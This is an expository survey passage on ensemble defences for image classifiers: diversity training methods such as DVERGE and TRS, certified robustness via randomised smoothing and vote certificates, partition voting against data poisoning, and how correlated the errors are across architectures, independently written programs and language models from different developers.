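The ensemble trained only to separate its gradients looks strong under the one-step attack, but its accuracy falls to zero under a 50-step attack with half the budget. This is what we would expect if the training has changed the shape of the loss near each photograph without moving the decision boundary further away. The ensemble trained with the full penalty does much better, but its accuracy is still only 15.1 per cent at a budget of 0.02, which is well below the usual budget.

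Diversity accounts for only part of the improvement. Smoothness also matters, because a network whose loss rises slowly everywhere near a photograph is harder to fool, whatever the other members do. *TRS* reports that both parts of the penalty are needed and that smoothness contributes slightly more.

### Teaching members to ignore one another's fragile features

*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) finds the faint, non-robust features that one member relies on and trains the others to ignore them.

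Take a photograph of a dog, x, and a photograph of a cat, x_s. The method alters the cat photograph, within a budget ε, until one layer of member A responds to it almost as it responds to the dog:

x′ = the z that minimises ‖f_A(z) − f_A(x)‖², subject to ‖z − x_s‖∞ ≤ ε

where f_A is the output of the chosen layer. A person still sees a cat, but member A will usually return "dog". The alteration therefore contains patterns that member A treats as evidence of a dog. Yang and colleagues call this distilling the member's features.

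They considered rewarding the other members directly for making errors on "dog" when given x′. That reward has no upper limit, though, so training might never settle. Instead, they train the other members to label x′ "cat". The full procedure has four steps:

1. Train all the members in the ordinary way.
2. At the start of each further pass through the data, pick a layer at random.
3. For each batch, distil altered images from every member at that layer, using ten gradient steps.
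4. Update each member once, on the images distilled from all the other members, with the labels a person would give.

This method resembles adversarial training, except that no member trains on attacks made against itself. Member B can reduce its loss by relying on faint patterns that member A does not use, whereas adversarial training would discourage it from relying on faint patterns at all. Yang and colleagues wanted members to be able to use faint patterns because they help accuracy on unaltered images.

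The DVERGE paper illustrates the effect with slices through the l-infinity ball around a test image. One axis follows an attack on a separately trained ordinary ensemble, and the other is a random direction. In an ordinary ensemble, all three members and the ensemble itself have a boundary close to the image along the attack direction. After DVERGE training, the members' nearest boundaries lie in different places and lead to different labels, so their average stays correct over more of the slice. This looks like the favourable case in the opening example, in which the three dog slivers enter the ball from different sides. But each slice covers only two of 3,072 dimensions, and neither axis is a direction an attacker would compute from the DVERGE ensemble itself.

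At a perturbation budget of 0.03, only 3 to 6 per cent of the adversarial examples that fooled one member of a three-member DVERGE ensemble also fooled another. The share was 60 to 70 per cent for ADP, and above 80 per cent between two of the three members for diversity training. Transfer between members was less uniform in larger DVERGE ensembles. In one with five members, 79 per cent of the successful attacks on the second member also fooled the fourth.

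Yang and colleagues also tested attacks built on other models. They used ordinary ensembles to make thirty adversarial versions of each image, and counted an image as correct only if the defended ensemble labelled all thirty correctly. At a perturbation budget of 0.03, a DVERGE ensemble of three members scored 51.0 per cent and one of eight scored 65.0 per cent. An attacker who knows which defence is in use can train their own DVERGE ensemble and use it to make the adversarial images. Attacks made this way lowered the scores to 23.8 and 32.0 per cent.

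**White-box attacks.** An attacker who knows the members' weights does far more damage, as the last two columns of the table show.

| Ensemble | No attack | Transfer from ordinary ensembles, 0.03 | Transfer from ensembles with the same defence, 0.03 | White-box, 0.01 | White-box, 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 3 members | 93.9% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 0% |
| ADP, 3 members | 92.8% | 0% | 1.4% | 9.3% | 0% |
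| Diversity training, 3 members | 88.3% | 39.8% | 13.8% | 9.3% | 0% |
| DVERGE, 3 members | 91.3% | 51.0% | 23.8% | 37.4% | 2.2% |
| DVERGE, 8 members | 91.1% | 65.0% | 32.0% | 56.5% | 10.7% |

The three-member DVERGE ensemble is the clearest case in which premise 3 holds but premise 4 fails. An attack on one member hardly ever fools another, but an attack on all three fools the ensemble on almost every image.

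DVERGE moves the decision boundary further from the inputs. An ensemble of eight ordinary members has 2.8 per cent accuracy at an attack budget of 0.01. With eight DVERGE members, accuracy doesn't fall to 2.8 per cent until the budget reaches 0.04, so the attacker needs a change about four times as large. For three members the factor is a little over three. These gains are larger than those from a new seed and of the same order as those in the linear examples with unrelated gradients. They aren't enough because the starting distance was so small.

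Later tests agree with these findings. In the TRS experiments, DVERGE scored 37.1 per cent at a budget of 0.01, very close to Yang and colleagues' figure, and 10.5 per cent at 0.02. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested their attack on random choice using trios of ResNet-20s trained with ADP, TRS or DVERGE. None of the members was robust by itself, and the attack beat a standard one on all three trios, by a wide margin for TRS and DVERGE. These results are for random choice, so they don't directly measure the robustness of an ensemble that averages its members' scores.

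Averaging also makes an ensemble's robustness harder to measure. Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) found in *MORA* that leading attacks considerably overestimate the robustness of ensembles trained to reduce transfer between members, and they proposed an attack that changes how much weight each member receives. The white-box robustness figures for TRS and DVERGE are therefore probably too high.

### Adding diversity to adversarially trained members

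Yang and colleagues also trained ensembles adversarially, by attacking the averaged ensemble during training and updating the members on the resulting images. They then combined this method with DVERGE.

| Ensemble | No attack | Transfer, 0.03 | White-box, 0.01 | White-box, 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, 3 members | 77.2% | 73.2% | 69.1% | 48.2% |
| Adversarial training, 8 members | 79.4% | 74.9% | 70.9% | 48.9% |
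| Both methods, 3 members | 81.4% | 75.3% | 71.4% | 44.1% |
| Both methods, 8 members | 85.0% | 76.8% | 72.3% | 40.8% |

DVERGE and adversarial training take about the same time to train, so computing time does not explain the difference in their results. On one graphics processor, three ResNet-20s took 1 hour to train in the ordinary way, 10.5 hours with DVERGE and 11.5 hours with adversarial training. White-box accuracy at 0.03 was 2.2 per cent with DVERGE and 48.2 per cent with adversarial training. DVERGE's advantage is on unaltered images, where its accuracy is 14 percentage points higher.

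Adding DVERGE to adversarial training improved accuracy on unaltered images and under transfer attacks, but at the usual attack budget of 0.03 it reduced white-box accuracy by 4 points with three members and 8 points with eight. White-box accuracy at 0.01 rose slightly because the ensemble started with higher accuracy on unaltered images. With three members, the combined method kept 88 per cent of its correct answers under that attack, compared with 90 per cent for adversarial training alone. Yang and colleagues suggest that a network of fixed size can hold only a limited number of features, so the diverse fragile ones displace robust ones.

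Pang and colleagues had reported the opposite for ADP, finding that it raised an adversarially trained ensemble's accuracy under attack from 32.8 to 36.2 per cent at a perturbation budget of 0.02. The gain may not be real, because they measured it with the same ten-step attack that had overestimated the robustness of ADP used alone.

More recent methods start with adversarial training and are designed to coordinate the members better. Guo and colleagues derived one such method from their decomposition of the ensemble's loss. It pushes the members' predictions on attacked images towards right angles with one another, to increase both gradient diversity and cross diversity.

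Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Peers*, took a different approach, which they call collaborative ensemble adversarial training. With three members a, b and c, an attacked image that b gets right and c gets wrong is one where a's answer is likely to decide the result. When they train a, they give such images more weight. The added penalty is

e^(μ|h_b − h_c|) × |f_a(x̃) − f_a(x)|²

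where x is the original image and x̃ the attacked one, f_a is the list of a's scores, and h_b and h_c are the scores that b and c give the correct label on x̃. The second factor measures how far the attack moves a's scores. With μ = 5, the weight is about 55 if b gives the correct label 0.9 and c gives it 0.1, and 1 if they give it the same score. A similar term for unaltered images protects ordinary accuracy. The procedure then does the same for b and c. Unlike ADP or TRS, it does not push the members apart, but tries to make each of them reliable where the other two are split.

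With three ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10, the method reached 51.75 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.031. Li and colleagues reported between 34.70 and 47.71 per cent for six earlier ensemble methods. DVERGE scored 44.27 per cent, although the original DVERGE ensemble of three scored only 2.2 per cent under a weaker attack. Li and colleagues combined the earlier methods with adversarial training, which evidently accounts for nearly all of DVERGE's robustness in their results.

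Li and colleagues also removed parts of their own method and measured accuracy under a 20-step gradient attack.

| Training | No attack | 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble adversarial training alone | 85.51% | 56.36% |
| With an unweighted penalty on attacked images | 83.11% | 59.74% |
| With the penalty weighted by disagreement | 83.98% | 60.48% |
| With unweighted penalties on attacked and unaltered images | 85.32% | 58.43% |
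| Full method | 85.74% | 59.25% |

Under this attack, plain ensemble adversarial training, which does nothing to coordinate the members, scored 5 points more than the best of the six earlier methods, which scored 51.44 per cent. The full method added nearly 3 points. Weighting by disagreement, the only part that uses the other members, accounts for about 0.8 of a point, and the rest comes from penalties that one network could use alone. These comparisons rely on the weaker attack. AutoAttack lowers the full method's score from 59.25 to 51.75 per cent, and it may not lower the other scores in the table by the same amount.

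### Diversity or stronger members

DVERGE offers a more direct way to separate the two causes, because the choice of layer affects them differently. Yang and colleagues trained each ensemble by distilling features from a single layer. Using a deep layer produced members that shared fewer adversarial examples, while using a shallow one produced members that were individually harder to fool. The ensembles with stronger members did better. At a budget of 0.01, white-box accuracy was 39.3 per cent for the shallowest layer and 31.0 per cent for one of the deep layers. The ensembles with stronger members also did better under transfer attacks, where low sharing should have helped most.

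The distillation budget involves a similar trade-off. With five members, raising it from 0.05 to 0.07 improved accuracy under transfer attacks at 0.03 from 57.2 to 66.5 per cent, but reduced accuracy under white-box attacks at 0.01 from 48.9 to 42.3 per cent. Tuning the method on transfer attacks alone would therefore favour 0.07, the worse setting against white-box attacks.

Extra members contribute little once each one is robust. In tests by Yang and colleagues, increasing the number of adversarially trained networks from three to eight raised white-box accuracy at 0.03 by only 0.7 points. In tests by Li and colleagues, adding a fourth member raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1 to 1.5 points.

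The same computation might give more robustness if it were used for one larger network. These studies mostly compare ensembles with each other, so they don't settle this. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's seed-only experiment, a single ResNet-18 was about 3 points more robust than random choice among five smaller ResNet-20s. That comparison is only suggestive, because a ResNet-18 takes more computation than several ResNet-20s, and averaging the five might have done better than choosing among them.

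Single networks have achieved much higher accuracy under attack than any of these ensembles. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached about 74 per cent on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, some 22 points above the collaborative ensemble. They used a far larger network and a great many synthetic training images, so the gap reflects scale and data as well as the use of a single network instead of an ensemble.

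## Votes that come with a mathematical guarantee

Robust accuracy measured with attacks is only an upper limit, as the re-test of ADP showed. A certificate removes the doubt for a particular input. It is a proof that no change within the budget alters the classifier's output:

F(x + δ) = F(x) for every change δ of size at most r

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and has a certificate for at that radius. It can be lower than the true robust accuracy but not higher. If a classifier has 60 per cent accuracy under attack and 45 per cent certified accuracy, its true robust accuracy lies between the two. For an ensemble, a certificate on a correctly labelled image proves premise 4 for that image and budget.

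Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh (2019), in *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble*, note that calculating exactly how far a network's outputs can move is NP-complete, so practical methods calculate cautious bounds and fail to certify many images that are in fact safe. The bounds are tightest for networks trained to suit them, but these networks misclassify more unaltered images. The best single network they cite for CIFAR-10 had certificates for 21.8 per cent of test images at an l-infinity budget of 8/255, but labelled only 28.7 per cent of unaltered images correctly.

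### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 how to certify large networks without analysing their weights. Their version of randomised smoothing has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to every number in each copy, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the network on every noisy copy and find the most frequent label.
3. From the counts, calculate a cautious lower limit p on the probability that a noisy copy gets this label.
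4. If p is above one half, return the label with the certified radius R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, that has a share p of the area to its left. If σ is 0.5 and p is 84 per cent, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1 and the radius is about 0.5. If p rises to 97.7 per cent, the radius is about 1.

The proof works because moving the picture slightly moves its cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the new cloud mostly overlaps the old one. The winning label can therefore lose only a limited share of the cloud, and it keeps more than half if the picture moves by less than R. This holds wherever the network's decision boundaries lie, so knowing the weights doesn't help an attacker change the winning label within R.

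The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier as a whole, not to the network by itself. It covers perturbations measured in the l2 norm. On a CIFAR-10 image, an l2 radius of 0.5 guarantees safety only up to an l-infinity budget of about 0.009, less than a third of the usual 8/255.

### Smoothing an average of seed-only copies

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, averaged the scores of networks that differed only in seed and then smoothed the average. Consider the margin, the winning label's score minus a rival's. It varies from one noisy copy to the next, and the network changes its answer when the margin drops below zero. Averaging k networks leaves the mean margin unchanged but multiplies its variance by

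(1 + ζ(k − 1)) / k

where ζ is the correlation between two networks' responses to the same noise. The same expression appeared in the linear example, with the cosine between gradients in place of ζ, and here too the benefit has a limit.

Suppose the margin follows a bell curve with a mean and standard deviation of 1. It is positive on 84 per cent of noisy copies, so the radius is 0.5 when σ is 0.5. Averaging ten networks with ζ at 0.5 reduces the standard deviation to 0.74, which makes the margin positive on 91 per cent of copies and increases the radius to 0.67. Adding more such networks cannot raise the radius above 0.71.

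This use of an ensemble does not need premise 3. The attacker doesn't choose the noise, so the copies only have to differ in how they respond to random changes. Averaging evens out those differences, and the smoothing theorem turns that benefit into a guarantee against deliberate changes.

Horváth and colleagues compared a single ResNet-110 with an ensemble of ten on CIFAR-10, with σ = 0.5. Gaussian training adds noise to the training images, Consistency training also penalises outputs that vary with the noise, and SmoothAdv trains on attacks against the smoothed network. The last four columns show certified accuracy.

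| Training | Networks | Average certified radius | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 | 0.535 | 65.8% | 42.2% | 22.0% | 10.8% |
| Gaussian | 10 | 0.648 | 69.0% | 49.8% | 29.8% | 15.0% |
| Consistency | 1 | 0.708 | 63.2% | 48.8% | 36.0% | 22.4% |
| Consistency | 10 | 0.756 | 65.0% | 49.4% | 38.6% | 26.2% |
| SmoothAdv | 1 | 0.707 | 52.6% | 46.0% | 37.2% | 28.0% |
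| SmoothAdv | 10 | 0.730 | 52.4% | 45.8% | 38.8% | 30.4% |

The ensemble increased the average radius by 21 per cent with Gaussian training, but by only 7 and 3 per cent with the two stronger methods. A single network trained with either of those also beat ten networks trained with noise alone. As with adversarial training, better members matter more than additional ones. (The tests used 500 images, so a difference of 0.2 points is one image.)

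Three to five networks gave most of the improvement. On ImageNet with σ = 1, combining three ResNet-50 networks trained with Gaussian noise raised the average certified radius from 0.875 to 0.968.

Certifying one picture usually takes 100,000 noisy copies, so ten networks need a million runs. Using all those runs on a single network would help less, because extra copies make the estimate of the winning label's probability more precise but don't raise the probability itself. In one modelled example, going from one network to 50 increased the expected radius by 191 per cent, while giving one network 50 times as many noisy copies increased it by 28 per cent. Horváth and colleagues also reduced the computation needed when the user fixes the radius in advance. Their procedure starts with 100 noisy copies and adds more only while the answer is in doubt, which reduced the number of copies by a factor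 of up to 55.

### Gradients and margins

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, were less impressed by plain ensembles. At a radius of 1.5 on CIFAR-10, they report certified accuracy of 21.9 per cent for a single network and 24.2 per cent for an average of three, a gain they call marginal. Ensembling gave Horváth and colleagues' SmoothAdv networks about the same gain at that radius, so the two groups differ mainly in emphasis.

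Yang, Li and colleagues then asked what would make an ensemble certifiably better. Take an equally weighted average of members that are β-smooth, as in the theory behind TRS. Let M be the average margin of the correct label over a given wrong label, and G the length of the average gradient of that margin. The ensemble is safe within radius r if, for every wrong label,

G ≤ M/r − βr

and it can be safe only if

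G ≤ M/r + βr

Suppose M is 0.6, r is 0.5 and β is 0.4. The ensemble is safe if G is at most 1.0 and unsafe if G is above 1.4. For values in between, such as the 1.3 of a single member with a gradient of that length, the theorem doesn't establish either. Averaging three such members, with a cosine of 0.2 between each pair of gradients, gives a G of 0.89, which is safe.

The paper's theorem limits only the length of the average gradient relative to the margin. Identical members with short gradients would meet that condition, though the paper argues that shortening gradients too much makes networks less capable. The paper therefore overstates the theorem when it concludes that diverse gradients and large margins are necessary and sufficient for a certifiably robust ensemble.

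Ordinary networks have such a large β that the theorem guarantees almost nothing for them. Averaging the scores over noise limits β to 2/σ², but this is still 8 when σ is 0.5. Certifying a radius of 0.5 would then require a margin of at least 2, and margins can't exceed 1. Yang, Li and colleagues therefore use the theorem to design a training method and get the certificates from randomised smoothing. Their training rewards large margins and dissimilar gradients, and it raised the certified accuracy of three networks from 24.2 to 30.3 per cent at radius 1.5. This gain comes with a guarantee, unlike the cooperation between members in most earlier defences.

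*CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) varies the training noise instead. Each of five networks trains at a different noise level and learns from another network's scores, softened to a different degree for each. The system weights the members by their certified accuracy on separate images and smooths the ensemble as a whole. On CIFAR-10, with σ at 1, it reached 20 per cent certified accuracy at radius 1.0, against 11 per cent for a single smoothed network and 16 per cent for an earlier smoothed ensemble. A version with the same noise level for every member reached 15 per cent.

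With σ at 0.25, varying the noise raised certified accuracy at radius 0.75 from 31 to 36 per cent but lowered it at radius 0 from 79 to 76. The single network in these comparisons was also a weak baseline. No version of the system exceeded 25 per cent at radius 1.0, whereas Horváth and colleagues had already reached 36 per cent with a single network of the same architecture, a ResNet-110, using Consistency training.

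### Building a certificate from the members' own certificates

Jonas and Evans (2020), in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, examined two rules for combining the certificates of individual members. Under unanimity, the system rejects a picture unless all members agree, so one correct member with a certificate is enough to prevent a wrong answer. Under majority vote, more than half the members need certificates. With five members trained to resist attacks on different digits, combining certificates this way certified almost no majority votes.

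Certifying each member separately fails on images where, as in Dbouk and Shanbhag's analysis, an attacker can fool any one member but never two at once. No member has a certificate on such an image, even though the majority is always right. Jonas and Evans therefore merged the members and their averaged output into one large network and certified that network. They also proved that a certificate for the average is enough to certify unanimity.

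On MNIST, with an l-infinity budget of 0.1, joint certification of the average covered 78.1 per cent of images for a two-member ensemble and 85.6 per cent for a ten-member one, against 72.7 per cent for a single network. When all ten members had to agree, the ensemble rejected 9.7 per cent of unaltered images. But *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists a better-trained single network that outperforms all of these, with 94.9 per cent certified accuracy at the same budget, using the same family of proofs. Jonas and Evans also found that their methods could not yet scale beyond tiny networks.

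Mangal and colleagues give a sound rule for voting with separate certificates. It assumes the worst, that every member without a certificate could switch to the same rival label. The vote gets a certificate only if

certified votes for the winner > all uncertified votes + certified votes for any one rival

If three of five members have certificates for "cat", one has a certificate for "dog" and one has none, the vote is safe, since 3 > 1 + 1.

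Such a vote helps only if the members' certificates partly overlap. In Mangal and colleagues' example, each of three members has certificates for 50 of 100 images. If 75 images each have certificates from exactly two members, the vote certifies all 75. If all three members have certificates for the same 50 images, the vote certifies only those 50, the same as one member alone. If fewer than 50 images have certificates from at least two members, the vote certifies fewer images than one member does.

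They tested the rule on three copies that differed only in the randomness of training.

| Data and budget | Best copy, certified | Vote, certified | Best copy, no attack | Vote, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l-infinity 0.1 | 94.94% | 94.46% | 98.79% | 98.78% |
| MNIST, l-infinity 0.3 | 56.21% | 55.24% | 85.23% | 85.02% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 2/255 | 46.43% | 43.48% | 60.86% | 62.79% |
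| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 21.04% | 20.44% | 28.29% | 28.32% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 36/255 | 46.05% | 37.07% | 54.39% | 57.40% |

The equal vote certified fewer images than the best copy in all eight settings that Mangal and colleagues tried, including these five. They attribute this to too much overlap and too little diversity, but overlap can't explain the fall from 46 to 37 per cent. If all the copies had certified the same images, the vote would have certified those images too. Some copies must therefore have certified fewer images than the best copy, or different images. The rule is also pessimistic, so the votes may be robust on more images than it certifies.

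### The flaw in cascades

A cascade consults its members in a fixed order and returns the answer of the first one that has a certificate. Earlier researchers had treated that member's certificate as a certificate for the whole cascade. Mangal and colleagues proved that this is wrong, even when every member's certificate is valid.

Suppose the first member has no certificate on a photograph x, and the second has one for "cat". The cascade returns "cat" and reports it as certified. At a nearby picture x′, within the budget, the first member may have a certificate for "dog". The cascade then returns "dog" without checking the second member. Neither certificate is false, and the second member still outputs "cat" at x′, but the cascade now returns the first member's output instead.

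Mangal and colleagues built an attack that looks for such pictures and ran it on published cascades. It reduced the accuracy of one MNIST cascade to 11.2 per cent, from a supposed certified accuracy of 96.3 per cent. The best single member of that cascade had valid certificates for 95.5 per cent. On CIFAR-10 the attack broke 3 to 18 per cent of the supposed certificates. The remaining accuracy was still above the best member's certified accuracy, but it is only an upper limit on the cascades' robust accuracy.

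### A vote that needs no natural diversity

A vote can have a simple, exact guarantee against a different threat, poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into separate parts and trains one member on each. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part using only the example's own content, such as the sum of its pixel values, so adding or removing one example can't move any of the others. Each added or removed example therefore affects only one member's training data, and k of them can change at most k votes.

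Suppose 50 members vote 35 to 15 for "cat" over "dog". If ten of them switch from "cat" to "dog", the vote is tied at 25–25. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the label that comes first in the numbering, so the answer stays "cat" after any ten insertions or removals if "cat" comes first, but only after any nine if "dog" does. Altering an existing example counts as a removal plus an insertion, because the new version may go into a different part. The guarantee therefore covers five altered examples if "cat" comes first and four if "dog" does.

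The guarantee holds even if the members make the same errors and share the same weaknesses. Its strength depends only on the winning class's lead in votes, so it is greatest when the members agree. Copies trained on the same data have no such guarantee, whatever their seeds, because a single poisoned example reaches all 50 and might change every vote. Levine and Feizi gave each member a different seed, which made the members' outputs less correlated and the ensemble more accurate. The seeds don't have to differ for the proof to hold, but each must be fixed so that the same data always produce the same member.

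The drawback is that each member learns from only a small fraction of the data. On MNIST, at least half the test images had correct answers that were certified against more than 500 insertions or removals. On CIFAR-10, where networks need more examples to learn well, the certificates for half the images covered only nine. If the attacker can change labels but not images, every member can safely learn from all the images without their labels, and the CIFAR-10 number rises to more than 300 changed labels.

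*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poisoning any defence can withstand. If the conjecture is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner comes within a constant factor of that limit. The guarantee also covers backdoor attacks, in which poisoned training examples teach a network to respond to a pattern that the attacker later adds to test pictures. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this extension assumes the pattern would have no effect without the poisoned examples. An ordinary adversarial example breaks that assumption because it fools members trained on clean data, and every member receives the same altered picture.

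## Whether different architectures, data or developers give more diversity

Changing the random seed is the easiest way to add an ensemble member, but it leaves the rest of the training recipe unchanged. A builder can also change the architecture, training data or objective, or use models from different developers. These changes make the members' errors less similar on ordinary inputs, though often by less than people expect. Their value against an attacker is harder to judge, because most studies measure ordinary mistakes or transfer attacks.

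### Image classifiers trained in different ways

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared 82 ImageNet classifiers. They paired a standard ResNet-50 with networks that differed from it more and more:

1. the same recipe with new starting weights
2. different settings, such as the learning rate
3. a different architecture
4. a different training objective on the same images
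5. a different and much larger training set

Most of the comparisons used only networks with accuracies between 74 and 78 per cent, so that a partner's higher accuracy would not be mistaken for greater diversity.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues measured the share of test images that exactly one network of a pair classifies correctly, because on those images one network can correct the other's mistake. Bhojanapalli and colleagues' figures for ImageNet networks that differ only in their random seed imply a share of about 9 per cent, against 36 per cent if the networks' errors were unrelated. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that as the training methods diverged, the share grew and the pair's combined scores gave the right answer on a larger fraction of those images.

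The most different partner was ALIGN, a network trained to match pictures with text. ALIGN alone was 75.5 per cent accurate and the ResNet-50 76.5 per cent, but together they reached 83.4 per cent. Adding a small version of CLIP, another network trained on pictures and text, to a ResNet-50 raised accuracy from 76.2 to 77.7 per cent, even though the small CLIP alone scored only 63.3 per cent.

These gains came from specialisation. CLIP did better on man-made objects and the ResNet-50 on nature, and each tended to be more confident on the images that it alone got right. Networks with different architectures showed some of this confidence pattern, but it was not tied to particular classes. Copies with different starting weights hardly showed the pattern.

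Part of the benefit probably comes from the extra data. ALIGN and CLIP were trained on large datasets that were not used to train the ResNet-50, so they added new information to the ensemble as well as different errors. The experiments also used only unaltered images.

### Which shared traits help an attack to transfer

In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), Mamede, Neto and Sequeira trained 60 detectors to tell real faces from manipulated ones, one for each combination of six backbones (the standard networks the detectors are built on), two kinds of pre-training and five training sets. They made adversarial examples against each detector, with perturbations of at most 8/255, and tested them on all the others.

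Detectors that share one trait often share others, so the researchers compared pairs that matched on every other recorded trait. The table shows how many percentage points each shared trait added to the transfer rate. The second attack looks for changes that still work after small rotations, shifts and added noise.

| Trait shared by source and target | AutoAttack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 22.34 | 13.48 |
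| Pre-training | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Training data | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Broad type of architecture, with different backbones | 3.73 | 7.12 |

Varying the backbone therefore protects most against one attack, while varying the pre-training and data protects more against the other. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect would have to vary all three. Downloading several architectures that one organisation pre-trained on the same images varies the backbone but not the pre-training.

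Average transfer was low, at 7.2 per cent for AutoAttack and 19.5 per cent for the second attack, but an attacker with many detectors did far better. For each image and target, Mamede and colleagues checked whether any available adversarial example worked, leaving out those made on detectors with the target's backbone or its full training data. On average, at least one worked for 64.5 per cent of images. But different altered versions of an image could fool different targets, so this figure does not show how often a single version would fool most of the detectors in a vote. They also trained only one detector for each combination of traits, so the study doesn't show how much a new seed alone would reduce transfer.

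Andreina, Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning Against Transfer Attacks*, found that separate data and separate tuning made ensembles much more robust to transfer attacks on CIFAR-10. Each member was trained on its own part of the data, with its own learning rate and similar settings. Under attacks with a budget of 8/255, ensembles of seven such members kept their original label on 74 per cent of images, against 37 per cent for an ordinary ensemble of seven trained on all the data. Their accuracy on unaltered images was lower, at 81 per cent against 94 per cent for the ordinary ensemble.

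Those percentages also count images that the ensemble mislabelled in the same way before and after the attack, so they are not quite robust accuracy. The ordinary ensemble had neither the data nor the tuning, so the comparison does not separate their effects. The same change made no significant difference on a collection of clothing pictures.

Varying the architecture as well added nothing significant in that study, which seems to conflict with the deepfake results. One possible reason is that Andreina and colleagues built their attacks on several substitute networks at once, which may make the attacks depend less on the quirks of any one architecture.

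### Programs written by different people

Software engineers tested independent development decades ago with N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) examined the method's assumption that programs developed independently will also fail independently.

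In an N-version software experiment, people at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of one program. Each version went through a million automated tests, according to Jack Ganssle, editor of *The Embedded Muse*. A follow-up by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, describes the versions as extremely reliable individually. Yet two or more versions failed on the same input substantially more often than would be expected if they failed independently.

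Suppose each version fails on one input in 10,000. If failures are independent, two given versions fail together on one input in 100 million. There are 351 ways to pair 27 versions, so a million tests should produce only three or four joint failures. If the failures instead cluster on a few hard inputs, there can be hundreds of joint failures, even though the programmers never communicated. Hard inputs had the same effect in the earlier voting example.

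Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had set. Some proponents of N-version programming disputed the work, and the two later published a reply accusing these critics of misdescribing it. The experiment doesn't establish how strongly failures would coincide in other programs, but it shows that having different people write the programs does not guarantee that they will fail independently.

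### Language models from different developers

Language models allow a much larger test, since many companies train them separately. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the average was 60 per cent, where random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. Across 349 models on a second leaderboard, with more options per question, the average was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent for random choice.

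Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because question writers try to make some wrong options tempting, and two people who had never met might often pick the same one. But one pair of models from different companies picked the same wrong option on 99.87 per cent of the questions they both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Different company names are therefore weak evidence that two models differ.

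After controlling for the other traits in the analysis, models from the same developer agreed on errors more often than other pairs, by 2.2 points on Helm and 6.6 on the second leaderboard. Accuracy had a larger effect on Helm, where agreement on errors rose by about 5.5 points when one model in a typical pair was more accurate by one standard deviation. An ensemble of the best model from each company may therefore have members whose remaining mistakes are unusually alike.

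In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues put 305 four-option questions to 15 models from twelve developers. The best model scored 90.5 per cent and the majority vote 84.3 per cent. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. The models' answers grouped by ability more than by developer, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Google's Gemini than to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

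Majority voting did not beat the best model, but it made about 38 per cent fewer errors than the average of the 15 models, which was 74.6 per cent accuracy. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help is therefore true only in comparison with the best model. The vote counted a model that scored 57.7 per cent equally with the one that scored 90.5. A builder who already knows which model is best would do better to use that model here, but one who would otherwise pick at random gains a good deal from voting.

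At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but 15 models guessing at random would include at least one right answer 98.7 per cent of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵). The 98.4 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how much knowledge a better voting rule could recover, although the paper takes it as a sign that the group collectively "knows" the answer.

### The effective number of votes

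Correlated members carry less information than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measures this with a formula borrowed from survey statistics. If n members have an average error correlation of ρ, then

effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Averaging divides the variance of the members' scores by this same factor, as in the smoothed ensembles, so the effective number is the number of independent members that would reduce the variance by the same amount. It equals n when ρ is 0 and falls to one when ρ is 1. As n grows, it approaches 1/ρ.

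*SynthAVE* (2026) applies the formula to 21 language-model judges that check product labels for online shops. Their average error correlation was 0.36, so

21 / (1 + 20 × 0.36) = 21 / 8.2 ≈ 2.6

Judges from the same model family had an average correlation of 0.53, and judges from different families 0.34. At these correlations, the panel of 21 judges would have counted as 1.8 independent votes if all had come from one family, and 2.7 if each had come from a different family. Varying the family is clearly worthwhile, but it still leaves the panel far short of 21 independent votes.

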